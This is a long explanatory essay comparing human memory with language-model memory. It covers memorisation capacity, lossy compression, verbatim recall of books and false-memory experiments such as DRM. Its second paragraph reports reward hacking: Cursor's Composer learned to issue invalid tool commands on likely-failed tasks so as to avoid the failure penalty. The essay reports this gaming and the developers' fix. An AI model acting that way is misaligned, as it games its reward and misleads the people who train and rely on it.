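A few systems keep training while people use them. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a programming model that Cursor can update as often as every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It tests the new version for lost abilities before releasing it. In one comparison, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

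When Composer learned from users, its developers at first threw out examples in which the model gave an invalid command to one of its tools. The model learned to give such commands on tasks it would probably fail, because this let it avoid the penalty for failing. The developers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer's updates also pool many people's reactions, so although they work well for learning what programmers accept, they are poorly suited to remembering what an individual programmer said.

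*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) discusses a more ambitious attempt by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, in which a model works out which of its 27 billion parameters to change and changes them itself. The researchers tested this by having the model repair a broken version of itself, and larger models did better. Downes thinks people may come to see Fan's paper as a major turning point. That may be right, but repairing a fault is a different problem from taking in new facts for months without losing old ones.

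### The training cut-off date

Most models stop learning after training. Their training text ends at a *cut-off date*, and what their weights hold about the world stays largely fixed from then on. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed it back in September 2022. A model whose training text ended in summer 2022 will keep calling the city Nur-Sultan, even if many users correct it.

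A model's knowledge thins out in the months before its cut-off date, because people keep writing about an event for years after it happens. Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues found in 2024 that models' knowledge of some sources was effectively older than their stated cut-off, partly because new collections of web pages contain many old pages. A model trained on articles about Kazakhstan's capital changing its name back to Astana will also have been trained on three years of articles that call it Nur-Sultan, and training doesn't automatically favour the latest articles.

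People's knowledge goes out of date too. Many adults, for example, still think there are nine planets. But they usually know roughly how long ago they left school, whereas a model has no information about how much time has passed since its training cut-off unless the prompt gives the date.

Developers compensate by connecting models to search engines. The software adds the search results to the prompt, which doesn't overwrite anything in the model's weights. Saved notes, such as a line about a user's peanut allergy, work the same way. Users can also delete or correct these notes, which people can't do directly with their own memories.

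Search helps only if the model uses it, and a model that is confident about Nur-Sultan may not search. If it does, it may find pages from both periods and have to work out which is current. It may also stick with what is in its weights, as some models did when Fouilhé and colleagues told them that London was the capital of Poland. Old notes can lead to similar errors, since Wang and Sun's models often answered with outdated values even when the latest one was in the prompt.

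## How much is kept: wording, meaning and lossy storage

A model has already lost most of the text it learned from, even if nobody trains it again. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, gives the best-known picture of this loss. It opens with a German construction company that photocopied a floor plan in 2013. The plan's three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but all three labels on the copy read 14.13. The Xerox machine saved space by storing a single image for patches of the page that looked alike, and the labels were similar enough to be stored as one. Because the copy was sharp, the errors were harder to notice than smudges would have been.

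Zip files use *lossless compression*, which allows exact recovery of the original. JPEG photos and MP3 recordings use *lossy compression*, which permanently discards some of the data, so only an approximation can be recovered. Chiang describes ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG of all the text on the web. He says it keeps much of the information but never the exact words, and fills the gaps with grammatical sentences, so readers don't notice the loss.

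People and language models both lose most of what they read, but they differ in what they lose.

### Rate and distortion

Claude Shannon's theory of lossy storage relates the amount of information kept, called the *rate*, to how much the recovered version differs from the original, called the *distortion*. The rate is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Less distortion requires a higher rate.

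Suppose you want to store 1,000 coin flips in 500 bits. You could write down half of them and guess the rest, which would get about 25% wrong. A better code spreads the errors more cleverly. For a long series of fair coin flips, the lowest possible rate per flip that keeps the share of errors down to $D$ is

$$R(D) = 1 + D\log_2 D + (1-D)\log_2(1-D)$$

With $D$ at 0.11, this comes to half a bit per flip, so 500 bits are enough to keep errors down to about 11%. Two memories of the same size can therefore lose very different amounts.

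The theory doesn't specify what should count as distortion. JPEG's designers chose to discard slight variations in colour that the eye hardly notices, and MP3's designers chose to discard sounds that people can't hear. Conklin points out in *I am, myself, a lossy compression* that an MP3 of a dog whistle would probably lose the only information in the recording.

During pretraining, the loss determines what a language model keeps, and it counts every token. If the model predicts "The capital of Australia is Canberra" but the text reads "Australia's capital is Canberra", the loss goes up, even though the two sentences mean the same thing.

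### How many bits a model can hold

The loss also offers a way to measure storage. If a model gives a token probability $p$, the model can be used to encode that token in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so text that the model predicts well takes few bits. But a model can predict text well without having memorised it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training line that states the value of $2^{100}$, which a model might be able to work out.

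They separate the two by comparing the model with a reference model, usually one that has learned general patterns from much more text. The memorised part of a passage $x$ is the saving that the reference model can't account for:

$$M(x) = \log_2 \frac{\max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\; p_{\text{reference}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

If a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 50 with the model under test, the model has memorised 150 bits of it.

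Morris and colleagues measured the most a model can memorise by training small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits of information. As they added strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters reached its limit at 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings' worth. Using 32 bits of precision for each parameter instead of 16 raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision added no storage.

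On ordinary web text, the models began to improve on unseen passages once the training text exceeded their capacity. One explanation is that a model that can't store every passage has to store what the passages have in common. This resembles the picture task, in which varied examples pushed people and transformers towards the rule.

Facts seem to take up more of a model's capacity than random strings. Allen-Zhu and Li, who also ran the invented-biography experiments, found that models stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit after 100 times. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of random facts perfectly, with up to 40,000 exposures. For larger sets, that model stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter.

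Basareh and colleagues nevertheless dispute that capacity grows in proportion to size, because the number of facts grew exponentially with the width of the network. But their parameter count leaves out the table that holds a list of numbers for each name, which made up 99% of the network in the largest test. With the table included, the figure stays near 2 bits. They also found that a well-tuned network needed less storage for symmetric relations such as "sibling", so a network can share some storage between a fact and its reverse, at least when it trains on both.

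Full-sized models show a similar limit. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models on 1,400 factual questions, ranging from easy to very obscure. Scores rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters, which explained 91% of the variation. Newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size, even though small models have become much better at reasoning.

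Li's explanation is that skills can be compressed and arbitrary facts can't. Chiang's essay illustrates the first point with a calculator program, which can replace a file of a million worked sums. But no program can work out the founding year of a minor museum. Even if you know it falls between 1500 and 2025, about 500 possibilities remain, and specifying the right one takes about nine bits.

### Why a model can keep more than 0.05%

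A model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, at 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they put at about 7 terabytes. At around four characters per token, the plain text would take up closer to 60 terabytes, but 7 terabytes is a reasonable figure for it after good lossless compression. Chiang reports that the record-holder in a contest to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia reduced it to 115 megabytes, and the same ratio would shrink 60 terabytes to 6.9.

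So the model has room for about 0.05% of the information in its training text. (Chiang imagined a server with room for 1% of the web.) The share of the knowledge it keeps can be larger, because text repeats facts and follows general rules. The capital of Australia appears in many different sentences on the web, and most of the bits in those sentences go on wording. A model that stores the fact once has kept everything they contain about the capital. Storing a general rule, such as how English forms plurals, saves bits in billions of places. Bits are also a poor measure of value. A stranger's phone number contains more bits than the answer to whether a mushroom is poisonous, because bits measure how hard something is to predict.

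But the capacity figure may be too high for obscure facts. Small models reached 3.6 bits per parameter by training on the same strings many times, and most obscure facts aren't repeated that often. In 2024 Xingyu Lu and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all of Wikidata, a public database of facts. Basareh and colleagues suspect that longer training would lower that number.

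### Training as compression

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, argue that pretraining is itself a form of lossy compression, and a nearly optimal one. They looked at a model's internal activity, $Z$, while it read a sample of web text. They estimated how much information that activity carried about the text so far, $X$, and about the text to come, $Y$, and took the ratio:

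$$\text{optimality} = \frac{I(Y;Z)}{I(X;Z)}$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. A model that kept only what helps it predict the next words would score 1.

In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the activity first gained information about upcoming text. Then, for most of training, it lost information about the preceding text, and the ratio moved towards 1. The 32-billion-parameter version did the same, but in the 1-billion-parameter version the ratio drifted slowly away from 1. Among 47 open models, those with higher ratios tended to do better on six standard tests, with a correlation of 0.52.

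This is decent evidence that models learn to ignore details that don't help them predict. However, the researchers could only count context of up to four tokens, and they used a simplified version of the theoretical limit. They also measured what a model retains of the text it is currently processing, not what its weights retain of text it was trained on months earlier, so the weights could still be a poor summary of the internet.

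### What people keep of a sentence

People forget exact wording very quickly. Sachs (1967), in *Recognition memory for syntactic and semantic aspects of connected discourse*, had people listen to short passages, one including the sentence "He sent a letter about it to Galileo, the great Italian scientist." They then heard a test sentence and said whether it was identical to one in the passage. When tested immediately, they noticed changes of every kind. After another 80 syllables, or about 27 seconds, they still usually noticed if Galileo had become the sender of the letter. But their accuracy was close to chance if only the word order had changed, as in "He sent Galileo, the great Italian scientist, a letter about it."

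For people, then, a change of meaning is a large distortion and a change of wording hardly counts, whereas pretraining penalises both. According to Long, Johns and Jonathan, most theories of reading hold that people store a text's explicit ideas and its overall gist. Over the years, people lose some kinds of detail faster than others. Former students of a cognitive psychology course forgot names faster than concepts, while their knowledge of research methods held steady.

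People sometimes remember exact wording, especially when it matters socially. In 1977 Janice Keenan and colleagues tested people on remarks from a lunchtime discussion they had attended. The participants remembered the wording of jokes and personal digs much better than that of neutral statements. Many people also know prayers and song lyrics word for word after hearing them hundreds of times.

### A billion bits

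In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer tried to estimate how much an adult remembers in all. He used experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, and compared their scores on later tests with those of people who had never come across the material. The comparison removed what anyone could guess, much as the reference model does for Morris and colleagues. People stored roughly 2 bits per second, whatever the material. Over 70 years of sixteen-hour days, that would come to

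$$2 \times 57{,}600 \times 365 \times 70 \approx 2.9 \text{ billion bits}$$

Allowing for forgetting, Landauer settled on about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

Merkle explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* that this method has the advantage of measuring what people remember, without requiring any guesses about the brain's hardware. Such guesses give far bigger numbers. Thomas Bartol and colleagues reported in 2015 that connections between cells in a rat's hippocampus came in about 26 distinguishable sizes, enough for each connection to store 4.7 bits. At that rate, 100 trillion connections could hold 470 trillion bits, nearly half a million times Landauer's figure. But nobody knows how much of that capacity the brain uses for separate memories.

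*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. In Twenty Questions, for example, a player thinks of a thing in a few seconds, and twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick it out from a million possibilities, which is about 20 bits. Someone who stored 10 bits every waking second for 70 years would have about 15 billion bits. If people can't take in and later report much more than that, Landauer's estimate of a billion bits is at least plausible.

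Still, his estimate has serious weaknesses. It assumes that people store information all day at the rate they do in a short experiment. A test measures only the details people are asked about, so someone who picks the right photograph from a pair may remember far more of it than their answer shows. The estimate also barely accounts for skills such as riding a bicycle.

The estimate also implies that a model with 280 million parameters could hold as much knowledge as an adult, and one with 8 billion as much as 29 adults. In use, a 280-million-parameter model shows less knowledge than an adult, so either Landauer's figure is much too low or bits are a poor measure of knowledge, and probably both.

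### Why people remember surprises

What someone already knows affects how much room a new memory needs. Strong chess players recall positions from real games much better than beginners do, but the advantage nearly disappears when the pieces are shuffled. *Rate distortion trade-off in human memory* (Nagy, Török and Orbán, 2019) reports the same pattern in a compression network trained on between 3 and 3,000 games. The more games it was trained on, the more accurately it could rebuild a real position from a compressed record.

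They also trained a network on sketches. At low rates it replaced unusual details with typical ones, redrawing rectangular glasses as round, for example. Like the labels on the floor plan, these sketches looked fine but were wrong, whereas an over-compressed JPEG looks blocky. People's memories seem to fail in a similar way, which helps explain why false memories can be so convincing.

But the basic theory doesn't explain why people remember surprising events particularly well. It implies that an efficient memory should drop surprising details first, because they take many bits to store and look like noise. Nagy, Orban and Wu, in *Interplay of episodic and semantic memory arises from adaptive compression*, suggest that people remember these events well because they are still learning what matters.

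Their example is someone learning to use a stovetop coffee pot. She pays attention to the beans and the grind, and ignores the water temperature. One day the coffee tastes terrible because the water was too cold. If she has forgotten the water temperature of every earlier cup, she can't work out what went wrong. She also couldn't keep track of every possible theory, because four variables allow 543 causal structures and five allow more than 29,000.

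Nagy and colleagues propose that the brain compresses routine events heavily but keeps surprising ones in a fairly raw form, as episodic memories, in case its current theory turns out to be wrong. The proposal draws on other people's experiments and hasn't yet had much direct testing. A language model keeps no such record, and what it learns from one surprising sentence fades unless the text appears again in training.

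### Robins and penguins

If people keep more detail than prediction requires, their concepts might show it. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories from experiments of the 1970s, in which people rated, for instance, how good an example of a bird a robin is. They then grouped the same items using *embeddings* from more than 40 models. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model.

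The models' groups matched human categories far better than chance, but the embeddings captured little about which members were typical. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, but in most models the correlation between such ratings and each word's closeness to "bird" was below 0.2. The models' groups also scored better than human categories on a combined measure of compactness and distortion. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people tolerate untidy categories because the extra detail helps them reason flexibly.

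The efficiency comparison is weaker than it sounds. Shani and colleagues measured distortion by how widely a group's members are spread out in embedding space, and they formed the models' groups with a method that minimises that spread. Human categories weren't formed to minimise it, so it isn't surprising that they scored worse.

The finding about typicality is more interesting, but it concerns embeddings rather than answers. A model whose embeddings put "robin" and "penguin" equally close to "bird" might still answer correctly when asked which is more typical. Shani and colleagues also found no link between their efficiency scores and performance on a standard exam, whereas Conklin and colleagues, who define compression differently, did find one for theirs.

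### Whole books in the weights

Language models can reproduce some texts word for word, contrary to Chiang's claim that anyone looking for an exact sequence in ChatGPT would only ever get an approximation. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel so thoroughly that it could reproduce almost the entire book from the opening few words.

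Commercial models can do this too. The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) describes a later study of 13 books and four such models. When prompted strategically, Claude produced nearly complete texts of four of the books, including *1984* and *Frankenstein*, and the other three models reproduced varying amounts.

Ordinary use may never reveal such copies. Cooper and the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, quoted in Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026), therefore count a text as memorised if anyone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model by any means. Authors Alliance also describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on Haruki Murakami's novels. The models then reproduced long passages by more than 30 other authors, in some cases over 80% of a book. The models can't have learned those books from Murakami's novels, so the text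 must have been in the weights already.

Llama 3.1 70B has room to memorise a great many books, but nowhere near all of its training data. The first Harry Potter novel has about 77,000 words, or 100,000 tokens. Suppose a good model that had never seen the book would need 3 bits to encode each token. Memorising it would then take 300,000 bits, about a millionth of the 252 billion bits that Llama 3.1 70B can hold at 3.6 bits per parameter. Memorising all 15 trillion tokens of its training data at the same rate would take 45 trillion bits, about 180 times its capacity.

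Which texts get that room probably depends mostly on repetition. If a passage takes $b$ bits to store and appears $n$ times in the training text, storing it can save up to $nb$ bits of loss. Storing a famous page that appears a thousand times can save a thousand times as much as storing a forum post that appears once and takes the same space. A lossy compressor with limited room should therefore keep often-repeated passages word for word. When Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from a large enough collection of text, their models completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen.

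So lossy compression can keep word-for-word copies, though they don't fit the comparison with a JPEG, which is blurry all over. People can also memorise long texts word for word. The Quran is about as long as the first Harry Potter novel, and many thousands of people know it by heart. But they generally spend years memorising it deliberately, whereas a model memorises novels as a by-product of learning to predict text.

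### Copying or learning?

Alex Reisner argues in The Atlantic that memorisation undermines the claim that models learn. In his view, a model stores information and looks it up rather than absorbing it as a human mind does, and technology companies talk about learning because it makes their use of books sound harmless. A German court reasoned similarly when it ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics, comparing the model to MP3 and JPEG files.

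The law professor Matthew Sag, in *The Fallacy of Compression*, replies that "compression" is technically accurate but misleading. Computer scientists could just as well call the process abstraction or learning. "Compression" makes most people think of an MP3, which sounds much like the original recording, but the word doesn't specify how much detail a model keeps. An MP3 encoder also discards the same kinds of detail from every song. It is hard to predict which works a model will memorise, so finding that it has memorised one novel doesn't show that it has memorised the other works it was trained on.

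Sag is right about that, and the results for the 200 books support him. Reisner is also right that some models contain what people would ordinarily call copies. Mark Lemley, one of Cooper's co-authors and a lawyer who has represented Meta and Stability AI, told The Atlantic he wasn't sure whether a model contains a copy or only instructions for making one. A zip file is also a set of instructions for making a copy, though the distinction may matter a great deal for copyright law.

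Both may be right about learning, because the same training produces copies and general skills. Allen-Zhu and Li showed that a model can recite a biography but be unable to answer questions about it, so a stored copy isn't enough for knowledge. But a model that has stored a copy of a text may also understand it, just as a person can know a poem by heart and understand it.

Chiang wrote that the comparison with lossy compression would no longer apply once models produced text as good as the text they trained on, and that a developer's willingness to train new models on that output would be a sign of this. Developers now routinely train models on model-written text, and Edman and Fraser's small model did better after another model had rewritten its training text. Chiang's condition is only partly met, because developers usually select or check the text first. Still, with some care, training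 on model-written text doesn't have to make the output steadily worse, as repeated copying was expected to.

This unevenness matters most to people who rely on a model's answers. A reader who sees a model quote *Frankenstein* perfectly still knows very little about whether it can quote a forgotten novel from the same year, or even get its plot right. MP3s are more predictable, since hearing one gives a fair idea of how the next will sound.

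## Remembering words that were never on the list

Someone who remembers the gist of a text but not its wording has to supply the details when retelling it. The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett described how people do this in his 1932 book *Remembering*. He had people read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story about a young man who joins a war party, realises that his companions are ghosts, and dies at sunrise as something black comes out of his mouth. The readers retold it about fifteen minutes later, then again after days, months or, in a few cases, years.

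The retellings became shorter and more like stories the participants already knew. Canoes turned into boats and seal hunting into fishing, the ghosts tended to disappear, and in one person's version the dying man foamed at the mouth. Bartlett concluded that people reconstruct a memory from a general impression and a few details, guided by what they expect, rather than replaying a stored record.

Bartlett gave his participants few instructions and reported almost no statistics. Erik Bergman and Henry Roediger repeated the experiment with stricter methods in 1999 and found similar distortions. But in 1967, Alan Gauld and Geoffrey Stephenson found that people invented less when told to be strictly accurate, and could often pick out afterwards which parts they had made up. Some of Bartlett's participants may therefore have been adding details to tell a good story, rather than misremembering.

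### The missing word

A list of words allows a cleaner test, because each word either was on the list or wasn't. *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception* quotes an 1894 report by E. A. Kirkpatrick about students who had heard words such as "thimble" and "knife". Many of them later wrongly listed "needle" and "fork" too.

In 1959 James Deese read people lists of words that all related to one missing word. For some lists, such as the one for "sleep", over 40% of people recalled the missing word, but nobody did for the "butterfly" list. The difference depended on how readily the words on the list brought the missing word to mind. "Bed" makes people think of sleep, but few of the words on the "butterfly" list make anyone think of butterflies.

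Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived the test in 1995, and psychologists now call it the Deese-Roediger-McDermott, or DRM, test. In their main experiment, 30 students heard sixteen lists of fifteen words each. One list included "bed," "rest," "awake," "tired" and "dream." After half the lists, the students wrote down every word they could remember, with instructions not to guess. After the other half, they did arithmetic instead. They recalled 62% of the words they had heard and 55% of the missing words, which was more than the 47% they recalled from the middle of the lists.

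The students then went through a long series of words and said which ones they had heard. They accepted 81% of the missing words from lists they had tried to recall and 72% from the others, but only 11% of ordinary words from lists they had never heard. The researchers also asked whether they remembered hearing each word or just knew that it had been on the list. For lists they had tried to recall, the students said they remembered hearing 58% of the missing words and 57% of the real ones.

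*Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, a 2021 review, reports that the false memories can last for weeks or months and that warning people in advance reduces but doesn't eliminate them. Their frequency varies a lot from list to list. When Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, some produced false memories in 60% or more of participants and others in very few. In *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm*, people recalled an average of 2.13 out of 5 missing words. Those who recalled more of the real words tended to recall fewer of the missing ones, so the error isn't just a matter of some people writing down more words than others.

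*Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* summarises one explanation, which is that hearing "bed" and "tired" activates the idea of sleep, and people later fail to work out whether they heard the word "sleep" or only thought of it. Another is that people store both the exact words and the gist of the list, and rely on the gist as their memory of the exact words fades. If the gist explanation is right, people who are worse at extracting a common theme should make fewer of these errors. Charles Brainerd and colleagues reported in 2008 that this is true of young children, who make fewer of them than adults even though their memory is worse in most other ways. The two explanations are compatible, and both require that the listener no longer remembers exactly which words were on the list.

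### Giving the lists to chatbots

Researchers have given language models the same lists, and the results seem to contradict each other. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) put twelve lists in the first message of a conversation, then asked in each of 168 further messages whether a particular word had been on any of them. They tried 30 versions of the instructions on each of six open models. The three largest models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, correctly rejected the missing words 99 to 100% of the time. In an earlier experiment with the same lists, people wrongly accepted about 70% of the missing words.

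Two of the smaller models did show the effect, but more weakly than people. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters accepted about 20% of the missing words, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion about 7%, and neither accepted any unrelated words. A small Qwen model accepted nearly a third of the missing words, but it accepted unrelated words just as often, so it was accepting too many words in general.

*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4.1 accepted 11.4% of missing words and 5.3% of other words that weren't on the lists. The paper calls this highly consistent with the human effect. The direction is the same, but the human rate is six or seven times higher. The two smaller open models in the same experiment made no such errors.

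Models can consult the list while answering, so it isn't surprising that they do so well at this. A person with the list in front of them wouldn't claim that it contained "sleep" either. The models may also have an unfair advantage, because the lists and many articles explaining the trick have been in print for decades.

A model can falsely recognise something as part of a text even when the text is in its prompt. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* also gave GPT-4.1 980 made-up pairs of objects and locations, then asked about real pairs and about new pairs made by recombining them. The model wrongly accepted 17% of the new pairs when each object and location had appeared in only one pair, and 53% when each had appeared in twenty. It still recognised at least 97% of the real pairs. Attention compares the question with everything earlier in the prompt and returns a mixture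 weighted by similarity, so a new combination of very familiar parts can probably look like a match. People made the same kind of error in a 1983 experiment, accepting 9% of new combinations when the parts had appeared once and 22% when they had appeared four times.

### Memories made of similarity

Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, got much more human-looking results from a different kind of system. Most of them work at a company called Sentra, and they tested a retrieval model, which helps search software find text with a similar meaning, rather than a chatbot. It turns each word or passage into an embedding, and the software compares two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by the angle between them:

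$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in exactly the same direction, and lower the further apart they point. The researchers computed embeddings for the words on 24 of the 1995 lists, then counted a test word as "remembered" if its similarity to the studied words was above 0.82. They chose that threshold because it rejected every unrelated word. The embeddings of the missing words lay among those of the studied words, and the system accepted 14 of the 24 missing words (58.3%).

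Ray Barman and colleagues stress how close this is to the human figure of 55%, which is how often students in the 1995 experiments wrote down the missing word unprompted. But the system's task is closer to the recognition test in those experiments, on which people accepted 72 to 84% of missing words. The match also depends on the threshold. A stored word has a similarity of exactly 1 to itself, so a system that compares a test word with each stored word separately could avoid the error entirely by accepting only perfect matches. It could not then find things by meaning, which is the purpose of a retrieval model.

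So the agreement between 58% and 55% is mostly a coincidence. The more important result is that "sleep" is so close in meaning to "bed" and "tired" that a system judging only by meaning has trouble telling whether it was on the list. Ray Barman and colleagues conclude that false memories come from the geometry of meaning rather than a flaw in the brain. That may be part of the explanation, but their experiment doesn't show that the brain decides what it remembers by applying a similarity threshold.

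### Removing half of a model's memory

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that switched the error on and off within the same model. A transformer's attention relies on a separate record of every token in the prompt, so it needs more memory as the prompt grows. A recurrent layer instead keeps a fixed-size block of numbers and updates it with each new token, so information about all the tokens has to share the same space. Hybrid models use both kinds of layer.

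In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave hybrid models a list such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream". They then erased either the attention record or the recurrent state and asked whether the exact word "sleep" had been on the list. With both intact, the four main models never answered yes. With only the recurrent state, they answered yes 45 to 99% of the time. With only the attention record, three of the four answered yes at most 5% of the time.

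Falcon-H1-7B was the exception. With only its attention record, it accepted 60% of the missing words but also 56% of unrelated ones, so it seems to have lost the ability to reject words rather than confused "sleep" with "bed". The split was also less clear in two larger models, which the researchers tested less thoroughly. One of them, Qwen3.5-27B, accepted 29% of the missing words whichever half of its memory was erased.

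The table puts the main results together. Qwen3.5-9B is the hybrid model that shows the contrast most clearly.

| Who or what took the test | Said yes to the missing word | Said yes to other absent words |
|---|---|---|
| People in 1995, after arithmetic | 72% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, lists in the prompt | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, lists in the prompt | 11% | 5% |
| Retrieval model | 58% | 0% (by choice of threshold) |
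| Qwen3.5-9B, complete | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, attention record only | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, recurrent state only | 89% | 1% |

The results differ mainly because the systems kept different information about the list. Systems that could look up the individual words usually rejected "sleep", while those that had only a summary, or judged only by similarity of meaning, often accepted it. This supports the gist explanation of the human error, because keeping the theme of a list without its exact words was enough to produce the same mistake in a machine. It doesn't show that this is the only reason people make the mistake.

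The recurrent state also mixed up parts of words, because it kept the parts but not which ones belonged together. After a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight", models that had only this state tended to accept "sunlight", but rarely did when the list contained only one of the two parts. People make these errors too, and psychologists call them *memory-conjunction errors*.

One objection is that erasing half of a model's memory leaves it in a state it never encountered in training, so its answers might just reflect damage. Afendulev and colleagues partly answered this by combining the attention record from one prompt with the recurrent state from a second. Each prompt contained a small dictionary and an instruction to answer in a certain language. The models gave the dictionary entry from the first prompt in the language specified in the second, and most of the main models did so almost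 without error. The two halves still did different jobs in this test, even though neither was blank. But the researchers didn't try the swap with the word lists.

None of these experiments tests what a model learned in training. The lists were always in the prompt or in a separate store, whereas a chatbot answering a question about history without searching has to rely on its weights. A closer comparison with the students would be to fine-tune a model on the lists and then ask about "sleep" without showing it the lists. Since weights have too little room to keep most training text word for word, it is reasonable to expect similar errors, but these experiments don't show that.

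### Hinton and John Dean

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues that chatbots' false statements are nothing unusual. He said in a talk in Toronto that "they are exactly what people do, we do it all the time". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus transcribed and replied to these remarks in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*.

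Hinton's view fits how he has long thought about memory. In On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he recalls becoming interested in the subject at school, when a friend compared the brain to a hologram. Each half of a cut hologram still shows the whole image, "just a bit fuzzier", whereas a filing cabinet keeps each record in its own folder. If neither brains nor language models store each memory separately, both have to rebuild a memory whenever they need it and will sometimes get it wrong.

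According to TeamDay's glossary entry *Confabulation*, Hinton's evidence that people do this includes John Dean's testimony. In June 1973, Dean, who had been President Nixon's White House lawyer, told the Senate committee investigating the Watergate break-in about dozens of meetings, in such detail that reporters called him a human tape recorder. A few weeks later, the committee learned that Nixon had been secretly recording his conversations.

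Ulric Neisser's 1981 paper *John Dean's Memory* compared Dean's testimony with transcripts of two of his meetings with Nixon. Dean testified that when he arrived at the first, in September 1972, Nixon asked him to sit down, said his chief of staff had kept him informed, and praised Dean's work. In the transcript, Nixon says none of this when Dean comes in. Dean was more accurate about the second meeting, the following March, where he had warned of a cancer growing on the presidency, but he had prepared that speech. Elsewhere he remembered even the gist of conversations poorly, unless he had rehearsed it or heard the same thing many times. He also tended to remember himself as more central than he had been.

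Yet Dean was right about the most important facts, that there had been a cover-up and that Nixon was part of it. Neisser suggested that what Dean took for memories of single conversations really reflected what had happened repeatedly in many of them. If Dean was sincere, his testimony is a good real-life counterpart to the word lists, because he reported particular words that fitted the theme but that nobody had said.

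### Henrietta the chicken

Marcus replies that people make mistakes but rarely make things up wholesale. ChatGPT once falsely stated that he had a pet chicken called Henrietta. He says he has never met a person who would invent such a thing except as a joke. He adds that the same error can have many causes, so a resemblance between human and model errors doesn't show that they arise in the same way.

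He is right that Henrietta is a different kind of mistake from Dean's. Dean had attended the meetings and knew the people, and his errors were variations on something he had experienced many times. As far as anyone knows, ChatGPT had read nothing about Marcus keeping poultry. The equivalent in a word-list experiment would be a student who confidently recited a list without having heard one. Most people would say they hadn't heard the list, whereas a model's training can favour guessing.

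But Marcus goes too far when he treats invention as almost foreign to people. He makes an exception only for hallucinations in disorders such as schizophrenia, but some patients with brain damage also give detailed false accounts of their recent lives and believe them. Healthy people can also acquire whole false memories. In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people short accounts of their childhoods, supposedly from a relative, including an invented story about getting lost in a shopping mall. About a quarter came to remember the event at least in part. These people needed a false story from a source they trusted, though, whereas ChatGPT seems to have invented the chicken without being given one.

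Marcus's guess about where Henrietta came from also makes the model's error look a little more like a human one. An illustrator called Gary Oswalt worked on a children's book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*, and Marcus suggests that the model may have confused the two Garys. If so, it combined pieces of different texts much as a person combines "sunflower" and "moonlight" into "sunlight". Nobody has confirmed this, and it wouldn't explain why the model stated the result as fact.

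Hinton's argument has weak points of its own. His example in the Toronto talk was Marcus, whom he accused of making up an account of how neural networks work. Even if that account were wrong, it would be a mistaken theory rather than a false memory. Hinton also said that the networks store only weights, not text. That is literally true, but some models can reproduce nearly all of a novel from those weights, so they don't always have to reconstruct from gist.

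Hinton is right that sincere, confident and detailed accounts can be false in people as well as in models, and that a memory that keeps mainly the gist will tend to produce them. But his word "exactly" is too strong, because Marcus's point holds for facts the speaker has never come across, which healthy adults seldom sincerely make up. The difference matters in practice because the senators could get Dean's quotations wrong and still reach the right conclusion about Nixon, whereas ChatGPT's claims about Marcus's pets weren't even broadly true.

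### Hallucination or confabulation?

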